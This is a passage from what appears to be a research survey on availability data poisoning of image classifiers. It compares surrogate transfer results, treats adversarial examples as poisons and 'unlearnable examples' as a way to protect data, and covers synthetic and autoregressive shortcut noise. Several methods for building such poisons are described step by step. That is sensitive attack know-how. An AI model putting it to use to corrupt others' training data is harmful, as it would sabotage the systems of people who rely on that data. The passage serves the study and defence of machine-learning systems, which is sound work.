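Three years later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) produced the missing poisons against neural networks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They used the same inverse-Hessian formula without constructing the Hessian. Instead, they used conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method that finds the product of an inverse matrix and a vector from products of the original matrix with vectors, which take little computation. They also trained a separate network to generate thousands of poisoned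 images in one pass.

Their attack alternates between improving the poisons and training the model on them. A test of this schedule helps explain why alignment at the starting point predicts so little. When the model stayed frozen at its clean parameters during the attack, the poisons reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by only 0.05 percentage points. When the model took 20 training steps after every change to the poisons, they reduced it by 2.79 points. For a fully connected network, the reductions were 0.02 and 1.50 points. The clean model's poisoning gradient is useful only for very small changes to the poisons, and damaging poisons require larger changes.

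Lu and colleagues then tested transfer on all ten digits, using 42,000 training images and a poison budget of 3%. Each entry is the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Logistic regression as victim | Fully connected network as victim | Convolutional network as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
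| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Logistic regression was again a poor surrogate for networks. The matching surrogate was best or nearly best for both networks. But the convolutional surrogate did about as well as the matching one against every victim, and better against logistic regression. This is roughly the opposite of the rule for evasion, since attacks from the simplest surrogate transferred worst to the more complex victims, while attacks from a complex one transferred well to the simplest victim.

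The comparison is only suggestive because it varies the architecture but not the regularization, and Demontis and colleagues had warned that complexity is comparable only between models from the same learning algorithm. Lu and colleagues also did not measure the cosine between poisoning gradients, so the results cannot show whether the convolutional surrogate was unusually well aligned with the others or produced stronger poisons.

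They also found that two earlier attacks on classifiers of 1s and 7s became less effective as the training set grew, with the poison budget fixed at 3%. One of these attacks had earlier worked against networks trained on 1,000 digits, but on the full set of ten digits it reduced the fully connected network's accuracy by 0.37 points and the convolutional network's by 0.09 points. The large effects seen with 300 or 500 training images are therefore unlikely to carry over to large training sets at the same budget, and the ranking of surrogates might not either.

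Weak attacks make the evidence on transfer hard to interpret, because a poison that fails on a victim may simply have been weak to begin with. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives a sense of how much stronger attacks could be. Its method starts from a damaged set of parameters and searches for poisoned images whose parameter gradient cancels that of the clean data at exactly those parameters, so training can stop there. This is the same zero-gradient condition as in the derivation above, but the attack imposes it at a point far from the clean model instead of following it from that model in small steps.

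At a budget of 3%, the method reduced the convolutional digit classifier's accuracy by 9.55 points, compared with 1.11 for the attack of Lu and colleagues. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the reductions were 13.73 and 5.54 points, respectively. Part of the gain on digits came from pixel values outside the normal range. With the poisons clipped to that range, the convolutional classifier's accuracy fell by 5.87 points. Networks are evidently much less resistant to availability poisons than the early results suggested. But each poison was tested on the model it was built for, so these results don't show whether the stronger poisons also transfer better.

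Work on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, addresses the transfer problem more directly. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) criticizes attacks that optimize poisoned data against one fixed surrogate and assume that it will work on other models. It proposes repeatedly searching for the model on which the current poison works worst and optimizing against that model. This method is meant to handle a mismatch between surrogate and victim when the attacker cannot copy the victim's settings, and it needs no measure of alignment.

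Measuring alignment in deep networks might not settle the matter, because the cosine is informative only if the trained parameters change smoothly with the training images. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that they do not under standard training procedures for a small image network. Placing a normalization step earlier in each layer and scaling down the network's output made the parameters change much more smoothly. A poisoning gradient can therefore be nearly useless for one version of a network even if it is useful for another with almost the same accuracy.

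## Adversarial examples used as training data

The attacks on small classifiers relied on calculating how each poisoned pixel would change the trained model. With deep networks, an attacker can skip that calculation by training a surrogate on clean data, freezing it, making ordinary adversarial examples against it, and releasing those as training images. If these images ruin networks of many designs even though the attacker never modeled how the victims would learn, the most likely reason is that the perturbations contain patterns any network would learn, as the feature account predicts.

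The evidence starts with an experiment that was not an attack at all.

### Right answers from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that are useful on ordinary images. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they picked a target class $t$ and searched for a nearby image that the network would assign to $t$:

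$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(t,x',\hat w).$$

The search used *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a short way along the input gradient and pulls it back whenever it leaves the bound. It ran for 100 steps with a Euclidean bound of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues then replaced the original label with $t$, so the resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, with pictures of birds labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

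The target class was either chosen at random or set by a fixed mapping. With random targets, the visible content of a picture has no relation to its new label, so a network should learn little from it. With the fixed mapping, each class is relabeled as the next one in the list, so visible content predicts the new labels perfectly. But a network that relied on it would label clean pictures of birds as cats and have close to zero accuracy.

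The table shows accuracy on clean test images, in percent. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed toward a random class and relabelled | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed by a fixed mapping and relabelled | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The fixed mapping has the lower scores but is the stronger evidence, because the network had to learn from the perturbations while the visible content taught it a different label. On CIFAR-10, the network gave 43.7% of clean test images their correct label and only 16.2% the label that the visible content had taught. Accuracy was also well above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately, at 44% for the fixed mapping and 55% for random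 targets.

When Ilyas and colleagues built the images with an adversarially trained network instead, the accuracies fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for the fixed mapping. With the fixed mapping, the new network followed the visible content on 65.5% of test images. One would expect this if an adversarially trained network makes little use of non-robust features (patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse). The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because perturbations this small don't usually change such a network's predictions.

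As mentioned earlier, architectures that learn more from such images are also easier to fool with transferred attacks. This finding comes from five architectures trained on the fixed-mapping version, and it also held when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen class. Five architectures is a small sample, but the prediction could easily have failed, because there is no obvious reason other than shared features why learning more from mislabelled images should go with being more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

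### Leaked features, bugs and copied boundaries

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a flaw in the random-target version. An attack that pushes an image toward "cat" may also add faint cat-like features that a person could see if the features were stronger. A model can learn from even these faint features because the rest of the visible content is unrelated to the random labels. Goh took ten linear features from a robust classifier, all of which provably survive small perturbations, and trained a linear model on those features alone. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on the clean test set when trained on the random-target images, but only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-mapping images.

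So robust features account for some of the 63.3%, possibly more than Goh's linear model could detect. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure.) Goh's finding does not affect the fixed-mapping result. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the point and explain that they designed the fixed mapping partly to rule out such leakage.

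A more fundamental objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no transferable features. His attack on a ResNet-18, $f$, also uses ten other ResNet-18s, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, trained from different starting values. It minimizes

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

so the image has to look like class $t$ to $f$ and like its true class $y$ to the others. He then repeated the fixed-mapping experiment with these images and with ordinary PGD images, both at a bound of 8/255. All figures are percentages.

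| Attack | Reaches the target class on its own surrogate | Reaches it on a new ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled images | Test images labelled by visible content instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Both attacks almost always succeed on the surrogate, but the images from Nakkiran's attack do not fool other models, and models trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. He concludes that an adversarial example can be a feature or a bug, depending on the method used to find it. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed otherwise. They also added Nakkiran's images to their plot of how well models learn from adversarial images against how well those images transfer, and the new point fell on the existing trend.

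Nakkiran's result is some of the best evidence for the feature account of transfer, because removing what other networks respond to also removed what a new network could learn.

The reply by Engstrom and colleagues is weaker where it argues that PGD perturbations must contain more than a trace of the target class. Their evidence is that networks trained on these examples follow the perturbations more often than the visible content (43.7% against 16.2%). In Nakkiran's PGD experiment, networks followed the visible content more often (40.4% against 23.7%). His attack took 10 steps and theirs took 100, and the perturbation bounds also differed. The amount of the target class in an adversarial example evidently depends on how the attacker made it, which matters a great deal for poisoning.

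Nakkiran also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. Given any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that differs from it only on inputs that are not natural images, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. This seems right, so the account has to be about the features that networks actually learn. The relabelling experiments test those features, which makes them better evidence than the definition.

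Eric Wallace suggested another explanation, *distillation*, in which one model learns by copying another's outputs. The surrogate's predictions on the perturbed images match their new labels, so training on the labelled set might teach a new network the surrogate's decision boundary whatever the images contain. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the labels on Nakkiran's images match the surrogate's predictions just as well, but a new network trained on those images learns almost nothing about the true classes. Copying therefore seems not to be the whole explanation, though it may still contribute.

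### Why a small perturbation can describe a whole class

It is still odd that something resembling faint noise can teach a network what cats look like. A partial answer comes from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They study networks with one hidden layer, two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another. After long training, such a network separates the classes exactly as a linear function would, with weights

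$$v=\sum_k\lambda_k\,y_k\,x_k ,\qquad \lambda_k>0 .$$

The strongest perturbation toward class $t_n$ is therefore $\eta_n=\varepsilon\,t_n\,v/\lVert v\rVert$. Every perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by the sign of its label, so even one perturbation contains information about the entire dataset.

Now train a second network on the perturbed images $x_n+\eta_n$ with the new labels $t_n$. It also behaves like a linear function, with its own positive coefficients $\mu_n$. Because $t_n^2=1$, its weights are

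$$\sum_n\mu_n t_n(x_n+\eta_n)=\sum_n\mu_n t_n x_n+\varepsilon\Big(\sum_n\mu_n\Big)\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The first sum comes from the mislabelled images. If the new labels are random, its terms point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. The perturbation terms do not cancel, because each perturbation, multiplied by its label, points along $v$. With enough images, the second network therefore makes nearly the same decisions as the first, except on test images that closely resemble a few particular training images.

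This proof needs perturbations that shrink as the training set grows, which is unrealistic. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, gives a proof that drops this condition and holds for any data distribution. It assumes that the hidden layer is very wide, so that training barely changes any single neuron. The perturbation is then a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder that matters less as the number of pixels grows. The two networks agree on a test image if it lies far enough from both decision boundaries and the simplified functions that govern the networks give it the same class. More pixels always make this easier, while larger perturbations, more images or longer training help only up to a point.

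Neither proof applies to the deep networks in the experiments. In both, the "features" are sums of raw training images, and the two networks have the same design, so the theory covers transfer between separately trained copies but not between architectures. In the experiments accompanying the earlier proof, networks trained on perturbations added to pure noise instead of photographs recognized real handwritten digits with 28–33% accuracy, but did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Networks evidently learn little about natural images from perturbations alone.

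The theory also assumes that the first network has learned non-robust features. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, examine this assumption using artificial data in which robust features are sparse and non-robust ones are dense. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly the non-robust features under standard training, and that adversarial training shifts it toward the robust ones. Because the data are built to contain both kinds of feature, the proof shows which kind a network would mainly learn, but it doesn't show that photographs contain both.

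### The same images with their original labels

The relabelling experiment becomes a poisoning attack if the perturbed images keep their original labels. Nakkiran derived this from a symmetry. A training algorithm treats labels as arbitrary names, so renaming all the labels in the training set renames the trained network's outputs in the same way. When Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images pushed from class $y$ to class $y+1$ and labelled $y+1$, it gave clean images their correct label 43.7% of the time. Subtracting one from every training label would restore the original, correct labels. The network would then label clean images one class too low 43.7% of the time, for example by calling cats birds and dogs deer. By the same symmetry, it would classify only 16.2% of clean test images correctly.

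The two-class algebra shows what decides the outcome. With original labels, $y_n=-t_n$, and the second network's weights become

$$\sum_n\mu_n y_n x_n-\varepsilon\Big(\sum_n\mu_n\Big)\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The perturbations counteract the effect of the original images by pushing training toward the opposite of the correct classifier. If the two classes are the same size and all images have equal weight, the training set as a whole favors this opposite classifier once ε exceeds half the distance between the two class averages, because the attack has then pushed each average past the midpoint.

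Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, carried out this attack on deep networks. They replaced the two-level poisoning problem with an ordinary evasion problem against a surrogate whose parameters $\hat w$ stay fixed:

$$\max_{\delta}\sum_i\ell(y_i,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,\hat w).$$

A *class-targeted* version pushes every image of one class toward the same other class. Despite its name, it is still an availability poison. Both versions used 250 PGD steps and applied random training-style transformations to the images during the attack. The attacker altered every training image (a poison budget of 100%). "Attacker" is a slightly misleading word here, because the intended user is a company that wants to publish its users' photographs without letting others train on them.

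Fowl and colleagues used one ResNet-18 to create the poisons, then trained five architectures on them from scratch. The table shows percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.24 | 94.56 | 94.68 | 94.90 | 92.31 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 52.97 | 40.14 | 41.06 | 42.91 | 33.99 |
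| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 28.49 | 23.79 | 23.05 | 20.90 | 20.53 |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.08 | 6.22 | 7.15 |

With perturbations bounded by 8/255, nearly every victim model did worse than guessing. A ResNet-18 trained with random noise of the same bound still reached 90.52% accuracy, so the direction of the perturbations matters far more than their size. The untargeted figures somewhat overstate the typical effect, because Fowl and colleagues report one of their better poisoned datasets and say that others were much weaker. The class-targeted poisons were more stable.

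### What the victims learned

A network that had learned nothing would be right about 10% of the time, so accuracy below 10% shows that the victim networks had learned something systematic and wrong. They classified the poisoned training images with at least 99.9% accuracy. When Fowl and colleagues tested them on the unperturbed originals of the same images, accuracy fell to between 6% and 11%, so clean images behave like adversarial examples for a poisoned network.

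The pattern of errors is more specific evidence. If the attack on the surrogate had pushed dogs toward "cat", the victim classified clean cats as dogs. Cat features had appeared in its training data only in the perturbations on pictures labelled "dog", so it learned to associate them with that label. Across all ten classes, the victims' confusions matched the attack on the surrogate. There is no reason to expect such a match from a poison that merely disrupted training.

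Fowl and colleagues then relabelled the poisoned images with the surrogate's predictions. When the labels were the surrogate's full set of class probabilities, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the untargeted poisons rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. With only the surrogate's top class as the label, it reached 78.98%, and the other four architectures reached 74–79%. The poisoned images therefore contained useful information, but about classes other than their original labels.

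Wallace's objection applies to this experiment, since the victim might be copying the surrogate's decision boundary from its labels. As a control, Fowl and colleagues used the surrogate to label images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and trained new networks on them. The ResNet-18 reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other architectures reached 31–41%. The relabelled poisons achieved far higher accuracy, so copying cannot be the main explanation. However, networks trained only on house numbers still scored three or four times the rate of guessing, so the labels alone do convey something about the surrogate.

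Another experiment shows that the victim networks also learn from the visible content of the pictures. Fowl and colleagues took class-targeted poisons with corrected labels and removed every picture of a cat. The network could still recognize clean cats, which it knew only from perturbations on pictures of other things. Because the attack had pushed cats toward the frog class, the removed pictures were also the only ones labelled "frog". The network now tended to call clean frogs trucks, which was the label on the perturbed pictures of frogs. It seems to have learned what frogs look like from those pictures, and used this when it had no training examples labelled "frog".

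### No advantage from a matching surrogate

Fowl and colleagues built poisons on five surrogates (two ResNets, VGG19, MobileNetV2 and a plain convolutional network), and those built on ResNet-18 worked best against every victim. They reduced VGG19's accuracy to 10.98%, while poisons built on VGG19 itself reduced it to 20.88%. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell to 6.11% with the ResNet-18 poisons and to 9.60% with poisons built on MobileNetV2. The poisons on small classifiers, by contrast, worked best when the surrogate resembled the victim.

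This result fits poorly with the gradient account. If transfer depended mainly on how well two models' poisoning gradients align, a network should be among the best surrogates for its own architecture. But nobody measured those gradients in this experiment, and the attack didn't use them, so the result does not refute the redefined account. It suggests that how clearly a surrogate's perturbations express the features of each class can matter more than how similar the surrogate is to the victim.

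The capacity account does not fit the results any better. The plain convolutional network was a better surrogate than VGG19 or MobileNetV2 against every victim, but the ResNet-18 beat all three. Poisons from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which should have a smoother loss surface, were nearly harmless and left the five victims at 78–86% accuracy. This does not clearly contradict the capacity account, because strong adversarial training also makes a surrogate worse for evasion, and Fowl and colleagues do not say how strong theirs was. But the feature account explains the failure simply, since a robust surrogate makes little use of fragile features and so poisons made with it contain few of them.

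Reliance on fragile features also explains why adversarial training of the *victim* was the one defence that worked well. It discourages the model from using those features, and it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on class-targeted poisons to 83.01%. Blurring the training images gave 11.94%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 15.86%. However, adversarial training takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy on clean data.

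### Fooling a model and teaching one

The same perturbations can serve as evasion attacks and as poisons, but a strong attack can be a weak poison. Huang and colleagues, in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), reportedly found that adversarial examples made with 20 PGD steps, enough to fool a trained network, were poor poisons. Fowl and colleagues got their results with 250 steps. In their own comparison at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisons had 16.53% accuracy when they were made with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250.

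Nakkiran's table shows a similar contrast at the same bound. By the label symmetry, training on his 10-step PGD images with their original labels would have left a network at 40.4% accuracy, the share of test images that it labelled by visible content. Class-targeted poisons made with 250 steps left a ResNet-18 at 7.25%. Yet the 10-step attack had almost no room to improve as an evasion attack on the surrogate, because it already reached its target class on 99.6% of images. The two experiments also differed in their training settings and in the transformations used during the attack, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples are the extreme case, since they reached their target on 98.6% of images but as poisons would have left accuracy at 75.9%.

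An attack that fools a classifier more often can still be a weaker poison, because poisoning depends on how far the whole class moves rather than on how many images cross the decision boundary. In a simple linear example, half the images of each class lie 0.5 from the boundary and half lie 1.5 from it, so the average distance is 1. An attack that pushes every image just across the boundary fools the classifier every time, but it leaves the class averages almost on the boundary, so a new model that learns from those averages gets hardly any signal in that direction. An attack that moves every image 1.2 toward the boundary fools the classifier on only half the images, but it puts the averages 0.2 on the wrong side, so the new model learns the reversed rule.

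This probably explains why extra steps help. PGD gets most images across the boundary early, and the remaining steps make these already misclassified images look more like another class. Fowl and colleagues' results with other attacks are consistent with this. The Carlini–Wagner loss, in its usual form, stops improving once an image is misclassified by a set margin. Poisons made with it reduced the five victims' accuracy to 19–60%, compared with 6–11% for PGD. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, reduced it to 48–76%. Since Fowl and colleagues do not report how often each attack fooled the surrogate, weaker optimization could also account for part of the difference.

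A poison also needs coordination across images, which an evasion attack does not. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, reached 66.56% accuracy. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, untargeted poisons reduced this to 45.07%, while class-targeted ones reduced it to 3.57%. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted attacks tend to push images into a small number of classes. If pictures of hens, sharks and teapots all acquire ostrich features, those features are of little use for predicting an image's label, so learning them would barely reduce the victim model's training loss. If only hens acquire ostrich features, the features identify the label "hen" perfectly.

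The same reasoning predicts that the random-target images of Ilyas and colleagues would be less effective poisons than the fixed-mapping ones if both kept their original labels, even though models learned more from the random-target images when both were relabelled. This is because a random target is unrelated to the image's original class. Whether a model learns from an adversarial example therefore depends on the labels and perturbations of the other images in the training set.

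The damage also depends on how much clean data the victim has. With 10% of CIFAR-10 left clean and the rest poisoned, accuracy returned to 85.34%, slightly more than the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone. With half the data clean, the poisoned half made almost no difference (92.20% with it, 92.48% without). These poisons make data worthless to a victim who has no other data, but even a modest amount of clean data prevents most of the harm. They are therefore a much weaker threat than the small-budget attacks on digits, where the attacker could do damage by adding 3% to an otherwise clean training set.

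The calculation with class averages does not predict this recovery, because if nine tenths of the images point the wrong way, the overall average usually does too. A deep network can instead use visible content, which predicts the correct label on every image, clean or poisoned, while the features in the perturbations fail on the clean tenth. A small share of clean data may be enough to make visible content the better predictor. The feature account explains which patterns the victim can learn, but not when it will switch from one to another.

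The poison's effect seems to depend on whether the victim has clean images of the *same classes*. Fowl and colleagues also poisoned a face-recognition dataset, altering only the photographs of 50 people and leaving those of 10,525 others clean. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%. Nearly all of the training data was clean, but none of the clean images showed the 50 people the poison was meant to hide.

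## Poisons made with a linear model or with no model

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a linear classifier as the surrogate to make poisons that reduce the accuracy of deep networks almost to chance. The classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of pixel values, and it gets only about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images right. If adversarial examples make good poisons because they carry features that a deep surrogate learned from natural images, a surrogate that has learned so little should make poor ones.

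Like Fowl and colleagues, they alter every training image by at most 8/255 per pixel. Researchers who study protecting data this way often call the altered images *unlearnable examples*.

### Perturbation-Induced Linearization

The method, PIL for short, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier $f$ on the clean images.
2. Freeze it and search for a perturbation $\delta$ for each image $x$ with label $y$, in 30 small steps clipped to the bound.
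3. Subtract the perturbation, and release $x-\delta$ with the original label.

The search in the second step minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,u\big),\qquad \lambda=0.9 .$$

The first part is the ordinary classification loss on the perturbation alone. It is low when the linear classifier can predict the label from the perturbation. The second part measures how far the classifier's output on the altered image is from the uniform distribution $u$. It is low when the classifier gets no information about the label from the rest of the image.

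The first part causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the poisons with the usual random crops and flips, its accuracy was 13.12% with the first part alone and 90.71% with the second part alone. The second part mainly makes the results steadier when the victim's owner transforms the images in other ways.

It helps to see which way the first part pushes the pixels. If $w_k$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $k$, and $p_k$ the probability it gives that class on seeing $\delta$, the loss falls fastest in the direction

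$$w_y-\sum_k p_k\,w_k .$$

The image $x$ does not appear here, so all images of one class should get similar perturbations. Subtracting the perturbation removes the evidence the linear classifier uses to recognize class $y$. The first part of PIL is therefore close to an untargeted evasion attack on a linear model.

The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the 100 ImageNet classes.

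| Victim | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, PIL | ImageNet subset, clean training | ImageNet subset, PIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.11 | 12.77 | 66.00 | 2.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.54 | 20.32 | 71.20 | 2.26 |
| VGG-19 | 90.61 | 15.22 | 36.04 | 1.36 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.51 | 17.70 | 76.98 | 3.14 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 91.94 | 14.05 | 71.26 | 2.20 |

Making the CIFAR-10 poisons took 41 seconds on one GPU. Robust error-minimizing noise, a method whose surrogate is an adversarially trained deep network, took just over 15 hours and left a ResNet-18 at about 23%. (That method is designed to withstand adversarial training, so ordinary training is not its best test.)

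Liu and colleagues also tried skipping the first step, leaving the linear classifier with its random starting weights. The poisons were weaker but still worked. With random rotations during the victim's training, for example, the victim's accuracy was 27.99%, compared with 18.15% for the full method. On its own, the full method would be the best evidence so far for the capacity account, since the simplest possible surrogate gives a poison that transfers to every deep network tested. A random linear classifier is as simple as a trained one, but its input gradients have no reason to align with any victim's, and it has learned no features. Since it still produces working poisons, the surrogate may not be needed.

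### Noise that no model produced

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that the perturbations from several availability attacks are linearly separable by label, or nearly so. They trained a linear model on the perturbations alone, without the images. It fitted the labels of 91.5% of Fowl and colleagues' untargeted perturbations and 100% of the others, compared with 49.9% for clean images. The attacks had quite different objectives, none of which required linear separability.

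They concluded that the perturbations act as a *shortcut*, an easily learned pattern that predicts the training labels but is absent from clean test data. A network that uses the shortcut can reach near-zero training loss without learning what the objects in the images look like.

To test the idea, Yu and colleagues made shortcuts without using a model or any images. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around it, turned every coordinate into an 8-by-8 block of pixels, and scaled the result down until it was barely visible. The noise took under three seconds to generate and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 13.5%. A DenseNet-121 fell to 10.6% and a VGG-11 to 28.3%.

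Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, used a subtler pattern. They fill the first two rows and columns of a noise image with random values, then slide a 3-by-3 window across it. In each window, the last pixel becomes a weighted sum of the other eight:

$$x_9=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_8x_8 .$$

The weights $\beta$ are fixed for each class and colour channel. Two images of the same class get different noise because the starting values differ, but the same equation holds in every window of both images. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, can detect this easily. A filter with weights $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_8,-1$ outputs exactly zero at every position on noise from its own class. The paper gives a hand-specified three-layer network that uses such filters to classify the noise perfectly.

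The same ten sets of weights worked on three datasets. They reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, from 83.65% to 11.65% on STL-10 (larger photographs) and from 96.40% to 6.77% on SVHN (house numbers). On CIFAR-10, seven architectures ended with accuracies between 9% and 20%. The highest was for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The gradient and capacity accounts both depend on properties of a surrogate, so they don't apply to poisons made without one. They could still be right about poisons made with a surrogate, but a poison can work on many architectures without gradient alignment or a simple surrogate. PIL and the two kinds of noise all use simple patterns, and a linear surrogate is one convenient way to make them.

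### A feature the victim does not have yet

An adversarial example can only exploit features that the finished model already responds to, but a poison acts while the model's features are still forming and can introduce a new one.

Random directions on CIFAR-10 have a cosine of about 0.02, so random noise added to a test image should do, to first order, about a fiftieth of the damage of a white-box attack of the same length. But the same noise can determine the predictions of a model that has trained on it. Liu and colleagues added randomly chosen perturbations from the PIL training set to clean test images. The poisoned ResNet-18 predicted the perturbation's label, regardless of the image, 96.36% of the time. The figure for autoregressive noise was 99.52%.

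The feature account implies that patterns unrelated to the labels in clean data make poor poisons, but synthetic noise is a counterexample. The account can be kept only by defining a feature's usefulness relative to the *poisoned* training set instead of natural images. This redefinition is fair, because the victim is trained only on the poisoned set. But it loses the original explanation for why two models share a feature, which was that natural images contain it. Victims of synthetic noise share a feature because the attacker added it to all their training sets.

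The victims' mistakes also differ. Networks trained on Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poisons confused particular pairs of classes, because each class carried another's real features. Victims of PIL put most clean test images into a few classes, such as car, bird and truck, with very low confidence. This looks more like a network that cannot find the pattern it relies on than one that has learned each class's features under the wrong label.

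This weakens some earlier evidence for natural non-robust features. Adversarial training protected victims from adversarial poisons, which fits the idea that it discourages reliance on fragile natural features. But it also protects them from invented features. With training perturbations of 4/255, a ResNet-18 reached 83.36% accuracy on PIL poisons and 84.70% on synthetic noise, compared with 86.41% on clean data. A small perturbation can disturb any pattern faint enough to hide in an image, so the success of this defence provides little evidence about where the pattern came from.

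### Whether the shortcut has to be linear

Yu and colleagues argue that linear separability is sufficient for an availability poison, and their survey of existing attacks suggested that it might also be necessary. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the second idea. A linear model fitted only 39.58% of autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet these perturbations are among the stronger poisons.

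They also tried to remove the shortcuts by training a linear classifier on the poisoned images, taking its ten weight vectors (one per class), and deleting those directions from every image before training the network. If a linear shortcut causes the damage, this should prevent it.

| Poison | ResNet-18 accuracy, % | After removing ten directions, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37 | 90.16 |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 25.75 | 87.99 |
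| Adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues | 7.96 | 14.74 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77 | 13.03 |

For synthetic noise, deleting ten of the 3,072 dimensions restores nearly all the lost accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the linear shortcut caused the loss. For autoregressive noise, the deletion has no effect. Adversarial examples fall in between, because a linear model can classify their perturbations perfectly after the images are subtracted but can't find the same directions when the images are present.

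Linear separability is not strictly sufficient either. The 2022 paper includes a poison that adds one fixed pattern of random pixel noise to every image of a class. A linear model can separate these patterns perfectly. The poison reduced accuracy to 18.45% on a ResNet-18 and 9.96% on a DenseNet, but left a VGG-19 at 81.98% and an EfficientNet at 86.89%. At half the strength, it did not harm the ResNet-18 either. Yu and colleagues' own noise also failed when they left out the 8-by-8 blocks, apparently because random crops and flips scrambled it.

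So the pattern has to be one that this particular victim, under its own training procedure, will learn before it learns the visible content. This explanation could easily become circular if "easy to learn" only meant "the victim learned it". Autoregressive noise avoids this problem because its designers said in advance that convolution makes it easy to learn. A fully connected network has no convolutions, so it should be much less vulnerable to this noise.

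Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, report that autoregressive noise barely changed the accuracy of a three-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 (62.02%, against 62.12% on clean data), but cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 17.41%. Adversarial examples built on a ResNet-18 also hardly affected the fully connected network (61.03%). In this literature, transfer across "all architectures" usually means transfer across deep image networks, most of them convolutional.

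Zhu and colleagues propose replacing separability with *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They measure it between a victim's internal features for clean images and for poisoned versions of the same images. Across the poisons they tested, the loss of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy, whereas separability of the perturbations had a correlation of 0.03 with poison strength. The second figure is weaker evidence against separability than it seems, because most of the poisons are almost perfectly separable and nearly all are strong, which leaves little variation to correlate. Mutual information also has a limitation. One can compute it only after training the victim, so it is closer to a description of the damage than to an explanation of it.

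### Do victims become more linear?

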